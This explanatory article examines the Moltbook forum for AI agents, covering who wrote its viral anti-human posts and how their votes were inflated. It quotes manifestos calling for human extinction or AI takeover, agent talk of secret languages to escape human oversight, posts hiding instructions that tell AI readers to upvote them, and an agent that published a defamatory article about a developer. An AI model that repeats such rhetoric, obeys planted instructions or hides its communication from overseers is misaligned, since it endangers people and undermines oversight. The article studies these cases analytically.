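# Who wrote the viral anti-human posts on Moltbook

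## Moltbook and the degrees of human authorship

The technology entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Its rules let people read the forum but allow only agents to post, comment and vote. Within days, posts calling for human extinction or for rule by AI had spread to other social media and into the news. Some readers took the posts as early signs of machines turning against the people who made them, while others replied that people had written the posts. A person can take part in any of the steps that produce a Moltbook post, but both sides tended to treat authorship as a yes-or-no matter.

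An agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions, such as posting, without a person approving each one. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, the computer scientist Cohney (2026) describes a loop in which the model produces a command and the computer runs it, then pastes the result back as if the user had typed it, repeating until the task is done. The command may edit a document or send a post to a website.

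Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger, which people install on their own machines and talk to through a messaging app. It was called Clawdbot until 27 January and then Moltbot for three days, which gave rise to the names "Moltbook" and "molty", the site's word for an agent. OpenClaw was already popular. By 30 January it had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*.

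The forum copies Reddit's layout, with votes and threaded comments on posts grouped into topic communities called submolts. The homepage read "Humans welcome to observe", and the voting buttons do not work for human visitors. According to NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026), Schlicht wanted an agent to have something to do besides answering email, and described the forum as a place for agents to spend their spare time together. On 30 January the homepage showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. A week after the launch, Moltbook claimed to have more than 1.6 million agents.

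### From installation to published post

One of the posts Willison picked out in those first days is a useful example because nothing about it is sinister. In a post titled "My human gave me hands", in a submolt for small discoveries, an agent reported that its owner had connected an Android phone to it that evening, so it could now tap, swipe and scroll through TikTok. The documentation of OpenClaw and Moltbook shows how such a post gets written.

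The operator is the person who sets up the agent, owns its account and can instruct it. The operator installs OpenClaw, connects it to a language model and gets a folder of editable text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* encourages the model to be helpful, to "have opinions" and to treat its access to someone's life with respect. It contains nothing hostile to people. Operators can rewrite it freely, and NPR mentions agents whose makers had prompted them to act calmly or aggressively.

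To join Moltbook, the operator sends the agent a one-line message with a link to SKILL.md, the site's instruction file. The agent downloads the file and registers with a name and a short description. The site then issues an API key, a secret string that lets a program post as that account, and a claim link for the operator. The operator posts a verification code on X to activate the account. In SKILL.md, Moltbook presented this step as a guarantee of accountability, with one bot per X account. But an exposed database later showed about 17,000 people behind some 1.5 million registered agents. The verification step established that a person was behind the account, but at that time no part of the procedure checked whether a model was involved.

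After that the agent needs a reason to come back, and the heartbeat provides it. This is a timer that starts the model at intervals without any message from the operator. In January the default interval was 30 minutes, according to Clawdbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, and the standing prompt directed the model to read a checklist and consider outstanding tasks. Moltbook's instructions had the agent add an entry of its own to that checklist: if four or more hours have passed since the last visit, fetch the site's current heartbeat instructions and follow them. Accounts of Moltbook give sometimes half an hour and sometimes four hours as the agents' rhythm; the shorter figure is OpenClaw's default and the longer one is Moltbook's request. (OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains.)

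What the model writes at that moment depends on the text it has been given. At the start of a session, OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* explains, the program copies SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and several other files into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes any conversation. The model also receives Moltbook's instructions and the posts by other agents that it has just fetched. Heartbeats ran in the agent's main session, the same one in which the operator chatted with it, so an evening's conversation about a phone, or about the end of the world, could still be part of that text when the timer triggered a heartbeat.

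The model then writes a title and a text and runs the command that Moltbook supplied for posting. The request contains the submolt's name, the title, the text and the API key, but no record of what prompted the model to write them. The site checks the key and publishes the post.

Even the phone post, then, has no clear origin. The agent may have written it at a heartbeat, with the evening's work still in its context. Its owner may have asked for it, since SKILL.md says that agents' humans can prompt them at any time and gives "Post about what we did today" as an example. Or the idea may have come from the site. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by the management scholar Li (2026), quotes a version of SKILL.md that suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with that day. This uncertainty matters little for a post about a phone, but it is what people dispute when a post calls for extinction.

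### One hostile sentence, five origins

A sentence like "Humans have had their turn, and what comes next is ours" (an invented example) could get onto Moltbook in at least five ways.

The agent's operator may have typed the post. Anyone who holds an agent's API key can open a terminal, paste in the posting command and fill in the text, and Cohney points out that nothing stopped people from doing so. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. A post typed this way is human-written, and so is one that the operator dictates to the agent to send, because the words are a person's.

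In a human-prompted post, the operator asks for the message and the model chooses the wording. An operator might write, "Write something on Moltbook about humans being finished." The request can be anything from a bare topic to a full outline, and the most detailed requests are close to dictation. The agent doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled visit to post. SKILL.md included an instruction to act on such requests at once, and operators could use an OpenClaw command to trigger an immediate heartbeat with a line of text attached.

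A persona-driven post needs no request at the time it is written. The operator has already written into SOUL.md that the agent despises humanity and looks forward to replacing it. At a later heartbeat, the model produces the hostile text with that description in its system prompt, perhaps while the operator is asleep. OpenClaw also shipped an optional feature for erratic personalities. Clawdbot's *SOUL Evil Hook* documents a setting that swapped SOUL.md for a second file, SOUL_EVIL.md, either at random or during a daily "purge window". The sample configuration set a 10% chance of a swap per run and a 15-minute purge window at 9 p.m. each day. The swap happened in memory and left the original file unchanged. The developers removed the feature on 12 February 2026, according to OpenClaw's commit log. The feature shows how an operator could arrange for hostile text without choosing individual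 posts, but its existence is not evidence that anyone used it on Moltbook.

The idea may also have come from Moltbook itself. Version 1.7.0 of SKILL.md ended with a list of things to try, including "Start discussions about AI topics". An agent that follows this suggestion may well turn to relations between AI and people, and from there write the invented sentence. The hostility would then have come from the model, even though the site suggested the subject. Estimates of how common site-suggested posts were depend heavily on the counting method. Li searched 226,938 posts for patterns matching the suggestions and found 5,585, or 2.46%, more than half of them about the life of an AI. But Li also attributes the phrase "my human" to SKILL.md, and it appeared in 17.2% of the content from the site's first days. Strict matching misses posts that follow a suggestion in different words, while loose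 matching includes posts by agents that had only picked up the site's vocabulary.

The last case is the unprompted post, which most alarmed readers had in mind. The operator has kept the default SOUL.md or written a harmless one, nobody has asked for an anti-human post, and the model produces both the topic and the words. Even such a post would not show that the model wants what the post describes. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that models have had so much Reddit and science fiction in their training that they "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit". On this account, a forum full of agents is itself a strong cue, and anti-human posts are the sort of text that usually follows it.

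These cases are hard to separate, and it is hardest to establish that a post was "unprompted". An agent reads the feed before it posts. If the feed is full of manifestos that people wrote, a model with no hostile instructions may produce a similar one, and its operator could truthfully deny having asked for it. SOUL.md raises a similar difficulty because the default template includes an invitation for the model to revise the file over time. A hostile line in the file may have come from the operator or from the model in an earlier session, and only the file's history would show which.

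In all five cases, Moltbook readers see the same sentence under the same account name. Style is a poor guide to who wrote it, because a person can write like a brooding machine, and so can a model imitating such a person. The cases differ in what happened before the request reached the site, and any surviving records of that are mostly on the operator's own computer.

### Who chose the message, who worded it, who made it popular

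Much of the argument over Moltbook conflated three questions that can have different answers for the same post: who decided that the account should wish humanity gone, who worded the message, and who made it popular, through votes on the forum or screenshots elsewhere. The table gives the usual answers to the first two questions for the invented sentence. It also shows what determined the time of posting, which leaves a trace in the public record.

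| Kind of post | Who chose the message | Who worded it | What set the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Human-prompted | Operator | Model | Operator's request |
| Persona-driven | Operator, in general terms, through SOUL.md | Model | Heartbeat |
| Site-suggested | Moltbook the topic, model the hostility | Model | Heartbeat |
| Unprompted | Model | Model | Heartbeat |

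Popularity has no column because it does not follow from any of the others. A model could write the sentence unprompted, and it could go unread until a person with a large following on X posted a screenshot, so human promotion of a post is weak evidence that a human wrote it. An operator could also write the sentence by hand, and thousands of agents could then upvote it on their own schedules. Humans may be behind the votes too. SKILL.md lists "Upvote posts about [topic]" among the things an owner may ask for, and Cohney describes swarms of bots built to sway the voting.

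Cohney judged that the most viral posts were likely to be "human driven", meaning both manual posting and operators who script a theme in SOUL.md. NPR's report noted that people can prompt agents to say certain things "or to behave in certain ways". Both statements are fair, but both group the person who typed a manifesto with the person who gave an agent a gloomy temperament and left it running. The difference matters to someone worried about what models do when left alone, because the typed manifesto is no evidence of that, while the gloomy agent's posts are some evidence, at least of how far a model will carry a short description.

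The fact that a human was involved is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a post, because it is true of every agent that joined Moltbook in the intended way. A person installed the software, picked the model, wrote or accepted the SOUL.md, sent the link and vouched for the account on X. This is as true of the agent with the Android phone as of any that called for extinction. If such involvement were enough to make a post human, every post by these agents would count as human, and we couldn't use the label to distinguish between them.

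Setting up an agent does not give a person control over what it later posts. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy warned in the NPR report that an agent can make decisions its owner does not anticipate. Cohney is far more sceptical of the viral posts, but he also thinks human involvement does not make everything on the site inauthentic, and he finds the less popular activity more interesting. Saying that "the bots wrote it" or "a human did" is therefore too broad for a particular manifesto. A claim about its authorship has to specify which step the person controlled, whether the personality file, the request or the words themselves, and give evidence for it.

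## The viral anti-human posts and what their vote counts show

The posts at the centre of the dispute are hostile to humanity or claim supremacy for AI, and either drew coverage from several outlets or ranked near the top of the forum. Few posts meet both conditions, and good records survive for most of them. Docs.rs' *aidaemon 0.2.1*, the published source code of another AI assistant, includes a saved copy of Moltbook's list of its 100 most upvoted posts, with texts, posting times and votes. The newest post went up at 01:47 UTC on 4 February 2026, so the copy dates from then or shortly after.

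Two earlier counts date from 31 January. An account called Clawd_RD posted one at 13:12 UTC, and Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, published another later that day from their archive of the site. Comparing the three counts shows when the votes arrived, which matters more than the totals.

### The "total purge" manifesto

An account named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" in the general submolt at 23:42 UTC on 30 January. The post is about 200 words long, with a preamble that calls humans a failure and AIs "the new gods", followed by four articles. "The Human Plague" lists humanity's faults, including killing and pollution, and concludes that people are an error to be "corrected by fire". "Shatter the Cage" dismisses safety and ethics as cowardice and says machines no longer obey. "The Final Deletion" gives the goal as total human extinction and compares it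 to trash collection. "The World of Steel" describes the machines alone afterwards. The articles contain no steps, though the technology site nextpit called them a four-step plan. They specify no weapon, target or date, and contain no requests to the agents reading them.

On 31 January an X user called yeet listed the manifesto's four headings and the opening of a message from another account, Shellraiser, describing them as some of Moltbook's top posts of the day. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026) embedded that X post. The tech investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of the manifesto and called it "terrifying", according to Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*. The Sun singled it out as the most shocking post on the site, according to We Got This Covered's *AI agents just launched their own social media platform*. By 2 February,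 Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* had reported the "total purge" along with experts' doubts about it.

Some press coverage got details wrong. Landymore quotes the manifesto as saying that humans "do not need to exist", but the saved text has "deserve" instead of "need". In Hong Kong, The Standard quoted the preamble at length but named Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, as Moltbook's creator. It also described all 1.5 million registered agents as active.

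Clawd_RD counted 54,884 upvotes on the manifesto, and Riegler and Gautam counted about 65,000. By the time the list was saved, the manifesto had 112,194 upvotes, 768 downvotes and 2,306 comments. Many of the replies that nextpit read were dismissive or incoherent, and one agent, profwhiskers, compared the manifesto to the writing of an edgy teenager.

The same account posted "The Silicon Zoo: Breaking The Glass Of Moltbook" 78 minutes after the manifesto. The post complains that people watch the forum through one-way glass and parade screenshots of it on X and Reddit. It calls AI "the inevitable end of the carbon era" and closes with a hashtag about deleting the human error. It received 35,995 upvotes and 5,602 downvotes, an unusually hostile reception for Moltbook.

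None of this coverage identified the operator of "evil". nextpit suspected human influence, partly because of the username, but either an agent's operator or its model can choose that name.

The public research datasets are of limited help in identifying who wrote the posts, because they record only what the site displayed. Riegler and Gautam's archive includes both of the account's well-known posts. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, released 232,000 posts from the first 12 days with account names, timestamps, votes and comment threads intact, so anyone can look up what else an account posted and when. They also describe a rival collection of 44,000 posts whose compilers removed the account names, so it can be searched only by text. The saved top-100 list names the account that posted the manifesto as "evil" and gives its internal account number, but has no field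 for an owner or a prompt.

### Shellraiser and KingMolt

The anti-human post with the most votes on 31 January, "A Message from Shellraiser", no longer has its original text. It proclaimed Shellraiser's rule over the forum. Another agent, TommyToolbot, complained the same day about a post with 316,000 upvotes that told everyone they would be working for its author. Clawd_RD counted 316,480 upvotes for Shellraiser's message. On the saved list, the Shellraiser post with 317,295 upvotes has "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test" as both its title and its text. The counts are so close that this is almost certainly the same post, which someone had overwritten.

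The handle is Gal Nagli's, a researcher at the security company Wiz, and the most likely explanation is that Nagli was demonstrating a security hole. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database key, left readable in the site's public code, that let anyone read and change every table. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports Nagli's warning that outsiders could edit existing posts and hijack any account. Until Moltbook closed the hole, outsiders could therefore tamper even with the link between a post and the account displayed above it.

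Shellraiser's other posts suggest that the message was meant to promote a "new world order" with its own cryptocurrency. The account posted "I am born." at 04:25 UTC on 31 January and the message at 06:09. At 09:55 it launched a token, $SHELLRAISER, as the order's official money, and by 11:08 it had opened its own submolt as a "command center". Most of these posts are about ruling other agents. In "The Inevitability Principle", posted that afternoon, Shellraiser turned to humans, presenting government by AI as evolution and writing that the dinosaurs had no vote on the mammals. That post got 15,502 upvotes. In a post about expanding to X, which got 1,758, it looked forward to conquering "humanity itself".

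The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), who crawled the site in its first days, called Shellraiser "a platform admin" but gave no evidence. The token gave whoever ran the account a reason to want attention, but it doesn't show whether that person typed the posts, asked the model for them, or described a megalomaniac persona in SOUL.md and left the model to post on its own.

KingMolt's first post appeared less than two minutes after Shellraiser's message. It declares the account "PURE AGENT" and king of all Molt agents, and asks for upvotes as pledges of loyalty. It had 53,384 upvotes when the list was saved. A coronation post that evening reached 164,529, and a post launching a competing token reached 143,235. None of the three posts threatens people. They count as AI supremacy only in that an AI claims a throne, and its proposed subjects are other bots. KingMolt's operator is also unknown.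 In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Wondering About AI wrote that the accounts promoting both tokens sounded just like human cryptocurrency promoters on X, and that many of them probably were.

Riegler and Gautam's table of anti-human content has four entries: the two posts by "evil", Shellraiser's message, and "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", by an account called Shipyard. The Shipyard post is a doubtful inclusion. It opens with talk of agents throwing off their instructions, but then complains that "manifestos about destroying humanity" are cluttering the forum, and ends by advertising a third token.

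### Posts at the edges

In the grimmest and worst documented post of the set, a bot describes itself as "waiting for permission to end everything." Duque (2026), in *The agents are real but the hype is not*, credits Henry Chandonnet of Business Insider with finding it. The bot boasted of knowing 50,000 ways to end civilization, and the passage Duque quotes describes making people so distrustful that they can no longer agree on anything, even survival. Duque gives no account name, date or vote count. The post is counted as viral because of press coverage. It isn't on the saved list, where the hundredth entry has 1,075 upvotes, so it either had fewer upvotes, was posted after the list was saved, or had already been removed.

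The source of a reported batch of 118 identical posts reading "No more humans" is even harder to identify. None of them is on the saved list, and by votes they were not among the site's popular posts. An account called thehackerman had 59 duplicates, the most in Riegler and Gautam's sample, but those were requests for upvotes. Without account names or dates, it is impossible to tell whether one script sent the batch or many agents copied a slogan.

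None of the coverage above mentions "NUCLEAR WAR", a post by the account Cybercassi that got far more votes than the manifesto. It went up late on 2 February and had 695,907 upvotes within about a day. The first half argues that agents should not wish for human extinction, because without people nobody would repair the power grid or make new chips. The second half describes how AI will take over anyway: "We arrive in their homes as appliances and wake up as overlords." Unlike the manifesto, the post has something like a plan, in which agents move into household robots and vehicles and wait until people are no longer needed.

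Several other posts near the top urge agents to break free of human control. The most upvoted, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", had 719,007 votes. Accounts named SlimeZone, MilkMan, Jorday and WinWard posted similar texts in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Russian, with the Russian switching to English mid-sentence. The resemblance suggests a common source, though a weak model writing on a popular theme could also produce it. None of these posts calls for harm to anyone.

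The same is true of the posts about private channels and secret languages, which readers often grouped with the manifesto. Live Science mentioned hidden forums, secret languages and the "total purge" in a single sentence, and Landymore described agents as plotting when they discussed a language for talking "without human oversight". A wish for privacy differs from a call for extinction, though it may worry people who want to supervise AI systems. The specification for MOLT, an invented language on the saved list, includes a sample sentence meaning "I really value my human". Some of the private-channel posts also had a commercial side. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* noted that one agent was promoting a messaging app made by its own user.

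### Resolving the range of 65,000 to 315,000 votes

A summary of Riegler and Gautam's findings gave the anti-human manifestos between 65,000 and 315,000 upvotes. The low end is the count for the manifesto by "evil" (65,306), and the high end is the count for Shellraiser's message (315,446). The range leaves out the two lowest figures in Riegler and Gautam's table, 64,043 for Shipyard's post and 30,282 for "The Silicon Zoo".

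These figures can also confuse readers because they are scores, and a score appears to be upvotes minus downvotes. In the saved list, "The Silicon Zoo" has 35,995 upvotes and 5,602 downvotes. The difference is 30,393, very close to Riegler and Gautam's 30,282. Clawd_RD counted only upvotes and had 35,779. If scores are calculated this way, the three sources agree well.

| Post | Account | Posted (UTC) | Votes on 31 January | Upvotes on the saved list (about 4 February) |
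|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE | evil | 30 January, 23:42 | 54,884 upvotes at 13:12; later a score of 65,306 | 112,194 |
| The Silicon Zoo | evil | 31 January, 01:01 | 35,779 upvotes at 13:12; later a score of 30,282 | 35,995 |
| A Message from Shellraiser | Shellraiser | 31 January, 06:09 | 316,480 upvotes at 13:12; later a score of 315,446 | 317,295 (text overwritten) |
| I Am KingMolt | KingMolt | 31 January, 06:11 | No count | 53,384 |
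| We Did Not Come Here to Obey | Shipyard | 31 January, 15:13 | Score of 64,043 | 105,200 |
| NUCLEAR WAR | Cybercassi | 2 February, 23:09 | Not yet posted | 695,907 |

The manifesto's vote count roughly doubled between 31 January and 4 February, so any figure for it needs a date. On Clawd_RD's list it was the third most upvoted post of 31 January, but by 4 February it was twenty-ninth on the site. The posts above it included "The Magic Conch!", which consisted of two short exclamations praising a seashell and had 923,258 upvotes.

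### How many voters there could have been

The manifesto's vote count doesn't show that its votes were fake, even though its roughly 65,000 votes on 31 January were about twice the 32,912 agents shown on Moltbook's homepage the day before. The number of registered agents was rising quickly. A post by the agent eudaemon_0 had put the total at 1,261 early on 30 January, before the homepage showed the higher figure, and Riegler and Gautam recorded 1,489,468 on 31 January. By that count, there were more than enough accounts to supply every vote the manifesto ever received.

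Most of those accounts were agents in name only. Wiz found that Moltbook had no rate limit on registration. Websites usually set such a limit to cap how many requests one source can make in a given period. Without it, anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop that repeated the registration request with a new name each time.

The roughly 17,000 owners in the exposed database had an average of 88 agents each, but probably few had close to that number. Brach and colleagues cite independent analyses suggesting that a large share of the accounts may come from a single network origin. If so, a few people registered agents in bulk and the typical owner had one or two. Either way, the votes cannot be a count of people. Even if every owner had taken part, the manifesto's 65,306 votes would average almost four per owner, and the votes for Shellraiser's message more than eighteen.

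Far fewer accounts were active than were registered. Tunguz found 24,144 accounts that wrote 98,353 posts up to 2 February. Brach and colleagues found 34,905 that posted and 16,419 that commented in the first 12 days, and Li's two weeks of data contain 55,932 active accounts. By the evening of 31 January, the manifesto had more votes than the number of active accounts any of these studies found over a much longer period.

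That is suspicious, but it isn't proof, because an agent can vote without ever posting. Tunguz cites the usual rule of thumb that 90% of users on human forums only read, and if agents behaved similarly, 35,000 authors would imply hundreds of thousands of readers. Silent readers can't explain the largest totals, though. The top post on the saved list, an advertisement for a documentation tool, had 988,163 upvotes about 30 hours after it went up. If each vote had come from a different agent, two-thirds of all the accounts registered at the end of January would have had to find and upvote it, when only about one account in forty had ever posted anything.

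### Documented vote inflation

The timing of the votes is more telling than the totals. Shellraiser's message collected 316,480 upvotes in its first seven hours, an average of more than twelve per second. Over the next three and a half days it gained 815. The text was later overwritten, but that can't explain the sudden stop, because Riegler and Gautam still saw the original title that afternoon, when the score had already levelled off. Votes for a popular post normally taper off as it slips down the page. These stopped almost completely, which looks like the result of a program being switched off or failing.

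Other posts show similar signs. On 3 February an account called moltcaster published a greeting and three pieces of cryptocurrency commentary at different hours of the day. On the saved list they have 85,940, 87,293, 87,371 and 87,656 upvotes, and between 56 and 63 comments each. Independent readers do not give four different posts nearly the same number of votes. Downvotes also came in bulk or hardly at all. Of the 28 posts ranked above the manifesto, 21 had fewer than ten downvotes, while one by an account called MoltReg had 297,703. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of about 394,000 posts, found that downvotes were nearly absent across the site and that karma, the running total of an account's votes, had little to do with the quality of that account's content.

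Moltbook users described how the inflation worked. On 2 February an account called CircuitDreamer reported a flaw that let a single account vote many times on the same post, and published a demonstration. About a day later the report had 680,442 upvotes, which may have come from the demonstration. Another account had alleged on 31 January that the site failed to weed out repeat votes and that bots had farmed Shellraiser's karma. Both claims come from anonymous accounts on a forum where anyone could pose as anything, but they fit the bursts of votes in the record. Repeat voting could have produced those bursts without hundreds of thousands of accounts.

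The database hole presumably also let outsiders change vote totals directly, since Wiz reported write access to all tables. There is no sign that anyone did this for the anti-human posts, although someone did overwrite at least one post, the Shellraiser message.

Accounts could also ask for upvotes. In the early hours of 31 January, an agent account called SelfOrigin predicted that its post would reach the top of the general submolt and apologised for tricking other agents into upvoting it. When Clawd_RD counted, the post had 26,465 upvotes, the fifth most of any post that day. Another account, thehackerman, hid instructions in its posts telling any AI that read them to upvote the post and follow an account called Hackerclaw. *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts to two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January that involved SelfOrigin and thehackerman.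 *Agents in the Wild* (2026) also found clusters of puppet accounts and rings of bots acting together. A vote obtained in any of these ways may come from a real agent running a model, but it doesn't record an opinion about the post.

The evidence is less clear for the manifesto. It received about 55,000 votes in the first thirteen and a half hours and another 57,000 over the next three and a half days. It had roughly one comment for every 49 upvotes, a much more ordinary ratio than that of a 3 February post with 136,665 upvotes and 99 comments. But it had far fewer comments per upvote than eudaemon_0's warning about malicious add-ons, one of the most discussed posts on the site, which had one for every four. Riegler and Gautam left open whether the anti-human posts owed their scores to agents' engagement, manipulation or both. That question remains open for the manifesto, though the timing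 points strongly to manipulation for Shellraiser's message.

### Popularity and authorship

The vote counts do show that the manifesto was prominent. On 31 January it was near the top of the forum, where visitors would see it first, and yeet's widely copied post presented it as one of the day's top posts. The Express Tribune then mentioned its tens of thousands of upvotes. The manifesto was popular with human readers, whether or not it was popular with agents. Any votes that came from a script would still have helped put it in front of the people who took the screenshots.

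A high score is weak evidence of what most agents favoured, because upvotes were concentrated on very few posts. Tunguz calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for their distribution, where 0 means that every post gets the same number and 1 means that a single post gets them all. Two accounts, Shellraiser and osmarks, had received 44% of the votes on the site. The big success for osmarks was a rambling essay on whether the chatbot Claude resembles a god. Agents also appear to have favoured the opposite of the anti-human posts. On the afternoon of 31 January, an account called m0ther retold the parable of the good Samaritan as a rebuke to agents posting manifestos about power. That post reached 62,663 upvotes, but nobody reported it as a sign that agents had become charitable.

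The vote counts don't show who wrote the manifesto. People voted after the text was finished, and the same words could have received the same votes whether a person typed them, a model wrote them on request or a model produced them unprompted. The two posts from the "evil" account went up on the same night and share a theme, including the complaint that humans are "control freaks". Yet one has three times the upvotes of the other and less than a seventh of the downvotes, a difference that authorship doesn't explain.

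Even proof that someone had inflated the manifesto's votes would not identify its writer. Whoever did it may have wanted the post seen, or wanted to test a script on a highly ranked post. That person might be the operator of "evil", but anyone with an account could exploit the voting flaw, so a stranger could have raised the vote count of a post that a model had written by itself.

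## How people could write or steer an agent's post

In its first week, Moltbook accepted any post that arrived with a valid API key. People could get text posted in several ways, from sending their own agent a chat message to taking over someone else's account. Journalists and security researchers showed within days of the launch that most of these methods worked, but there is far less evidence that anyone used one to publish an anti-human post.

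### Telling one's own agent what to post

The simplest way was to use the messaging app to ask the agent for a post. Moltbook checks the agent's key, as it would after a heartbeat. The request survives only in the operator's chat history and the agent's session, and the session may not keep the exact words. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw summarizes older material when a session fills up.

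The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?* (2026) gives a harmless example. A reporter, Eve, told a bot, EveMolty, to read the forum and then ask other bots how they used it. On 12 February EveMolty published a post titled "Telemetry or Trust Theater? Show Your Agent Infrastructure Receipts". The post was human-prompted, because the reporter chose the subject and the model wrote the text. Forum readers could not have known that a journalist had asked for it.

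Some requests leave the subject open. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* supposes that operators' prompts vary widely, with "Post about whatever you want" among the loosest. An agent with that instruction posts when a person tells it to but picks its own topic and words, so the post counts as unprompted even though a person chose when it was made. Some agents may have posted only when a person told them to. A copy of SKILL.md on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw add-ons, advises agents without a heartbeat to check Moltbook whenever they think of it, "or when your human asks".

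There is one documented case of a person deliberately producing anti-human content. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reported that an X user called KookCapitalLLC published screenshots on 1 February of directing a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". The user may not have gone through an agent, because the caption was about humans "posting through the backend", which sounds more like text sent straight to the site. *Moltbook Exposed*, by a developer called Marco, includes a sample of such a direct post, titled "URGENT: My plan to overthrow humanity". It is a complaint about a human owner, followed by an admission that the post is a joke. The screenshots and the sample may come from the same demonstration. Either way, the person behind the screenshots publicised the trick, and none of the viral posts has that title.

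Another X user, the software engineer 0xCygaar, guaranteed that most of the top posts were "just humans pretending to be AI", because an agent left to itself posts "random AI slop". The Daily Dot rightly called the claim unverifiable. The reasoning is also doubtful. If Mollick is right about what models have learned from Reddit and science fiction, an unprompted agent may well write about machines turning on their makers. Li has better evidence of human prompting in the irregular timing of posts, but the timing would be irregular whether the operator asked the agent for a manifesto or typed it.

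### Writing a hostile persona into SOUL.md

An operator could also describe a hostile character in SOUL.md and let the agent write its own posts each time the heartbeat runs. Moltbook checks the agent's API key but never receives the file.

*When Agents Talk* lists two other files that shape an agent in the same way: HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist for scheduled visits, and MEMORY.md, which carries information from one session to the next. If an operator used HEARTBEAT.md to tell an agent to attack humanity on every visit, the posts would resemble human-prompted ones because the operator asked for the message, and persona-driven ones because the heartbeat set the time.

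Wilson and colleagues tested how strongly SOUL.md affects what an agent posts. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in the spring of 2026, with about 400 sessions each. Five used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. One had the default file, and the other four had invented personalities. Each of the five received a scheduled message to check Moltbook and "engage per your SOUL.md personality", with no topic given.

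Agents with different files wrote very differently. An argumentative agent called Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, while the default agent used 11. Oracle, whose file called for rare and confident statements, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while Explainer averaged 261. Changing the model had a smaller effect. Across five models, the average length ranged from 92 to 216 words, and the disagreement rate ranged from 11 to 20 phrases per 100 sentences.

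These results make the persona route plausible, but they probably overstate the file's influence. The experiment used only one agent per personality, and its list of disagreement phrases includes words as common as "but" and "actually". Unlike OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt, the scheduled message also reminded these agents of SOUL.md at every session. None of the personalities was hostile to people, so the experiment didn't test how readily a model would call for human extinction because a file described it as a misanthrope.

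Some models evidently refuse. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* mentions a 462-word reply to a "Nuclear War" post, apparently Cybercassi's, in which an agent explained why it "can't authentically play this character". Its operator may have given it a character to play, or the model may have taken the post itself as an invitation to role-play. Such a refusal is one of the few ways private instructions can show up in public text.

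An agent's public description is little help in working out who wrote its posts. *Form Without Function* found that the vocabulary of agents' bios and posts overlapped by only 2.3%, and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching the topic of their bio. Looking up the owner rarely helps either, since 71% of owners had a default picture and no bio. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents over a month, also reports that the agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as they interacted more.

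This appears to contradict the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but outsiders can see only the description an agent displays, and its SOUL.md may be quite different. An operator can register an agent as "a helpful assistant" and write the opposite in that file. *MoltNet* also found that agents posted more after a highly upvoted post and then drifted further from their stated persona. Upvotes may therefore change what an agent writes, and a hostile post could go further than its operator's instructions did.

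Several commentators were sure that people had steered the viral posts. Marco attributes every manifesto by a supposedly oppressed AI to a person who wrote that role into SOUL.md, but the example persona is made up. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) repeats a remark in MIT Technology Review by Cobus Greyling of the agent company Kore.ai that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of setting up an agent but too strong for individual posts, because the agents in the experiment went through hundreds of sessions without anyone giving them a topic.

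No SOUL.md from "evil", Shellraiser or any of the other accounts behind the viral posts has become public. A case outside Moltbook suggests what an operator could disclose. In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after the project rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously, called it a "social experiment" and described the setup, including the use of several models in rotation. Readers mostly had to take the anonymous operator's word for this.

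### Posting without a model

A person can post on Moltbook without an agent by sending the posting request by hand. *Humans can post on Moltbook*, on the forum LessWrong, describes this method and links to scripts for trying it. Posting this way also avoids paying for a model's output.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tested whether a person could post on Moltbook as an agent and published the result on 3 February. Rogers registered as an agent called ReeceMolty and, with help from ChatGPT, sent posts by copying the commands that Moltbook supplies to agents. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reported that Rogers found this pretty easy. The test proved that a person could pose as an agent on the site, but it did not link anyone to a viral post.

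The other accounts were no better at spotting people. Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* quotes a security professional who posed as a bot and wrote that the agents "didn't seem to notice a human among them". The professional tried to start conversations but got silence or spam in reply, and one bot tried to recruit them into a digital church.

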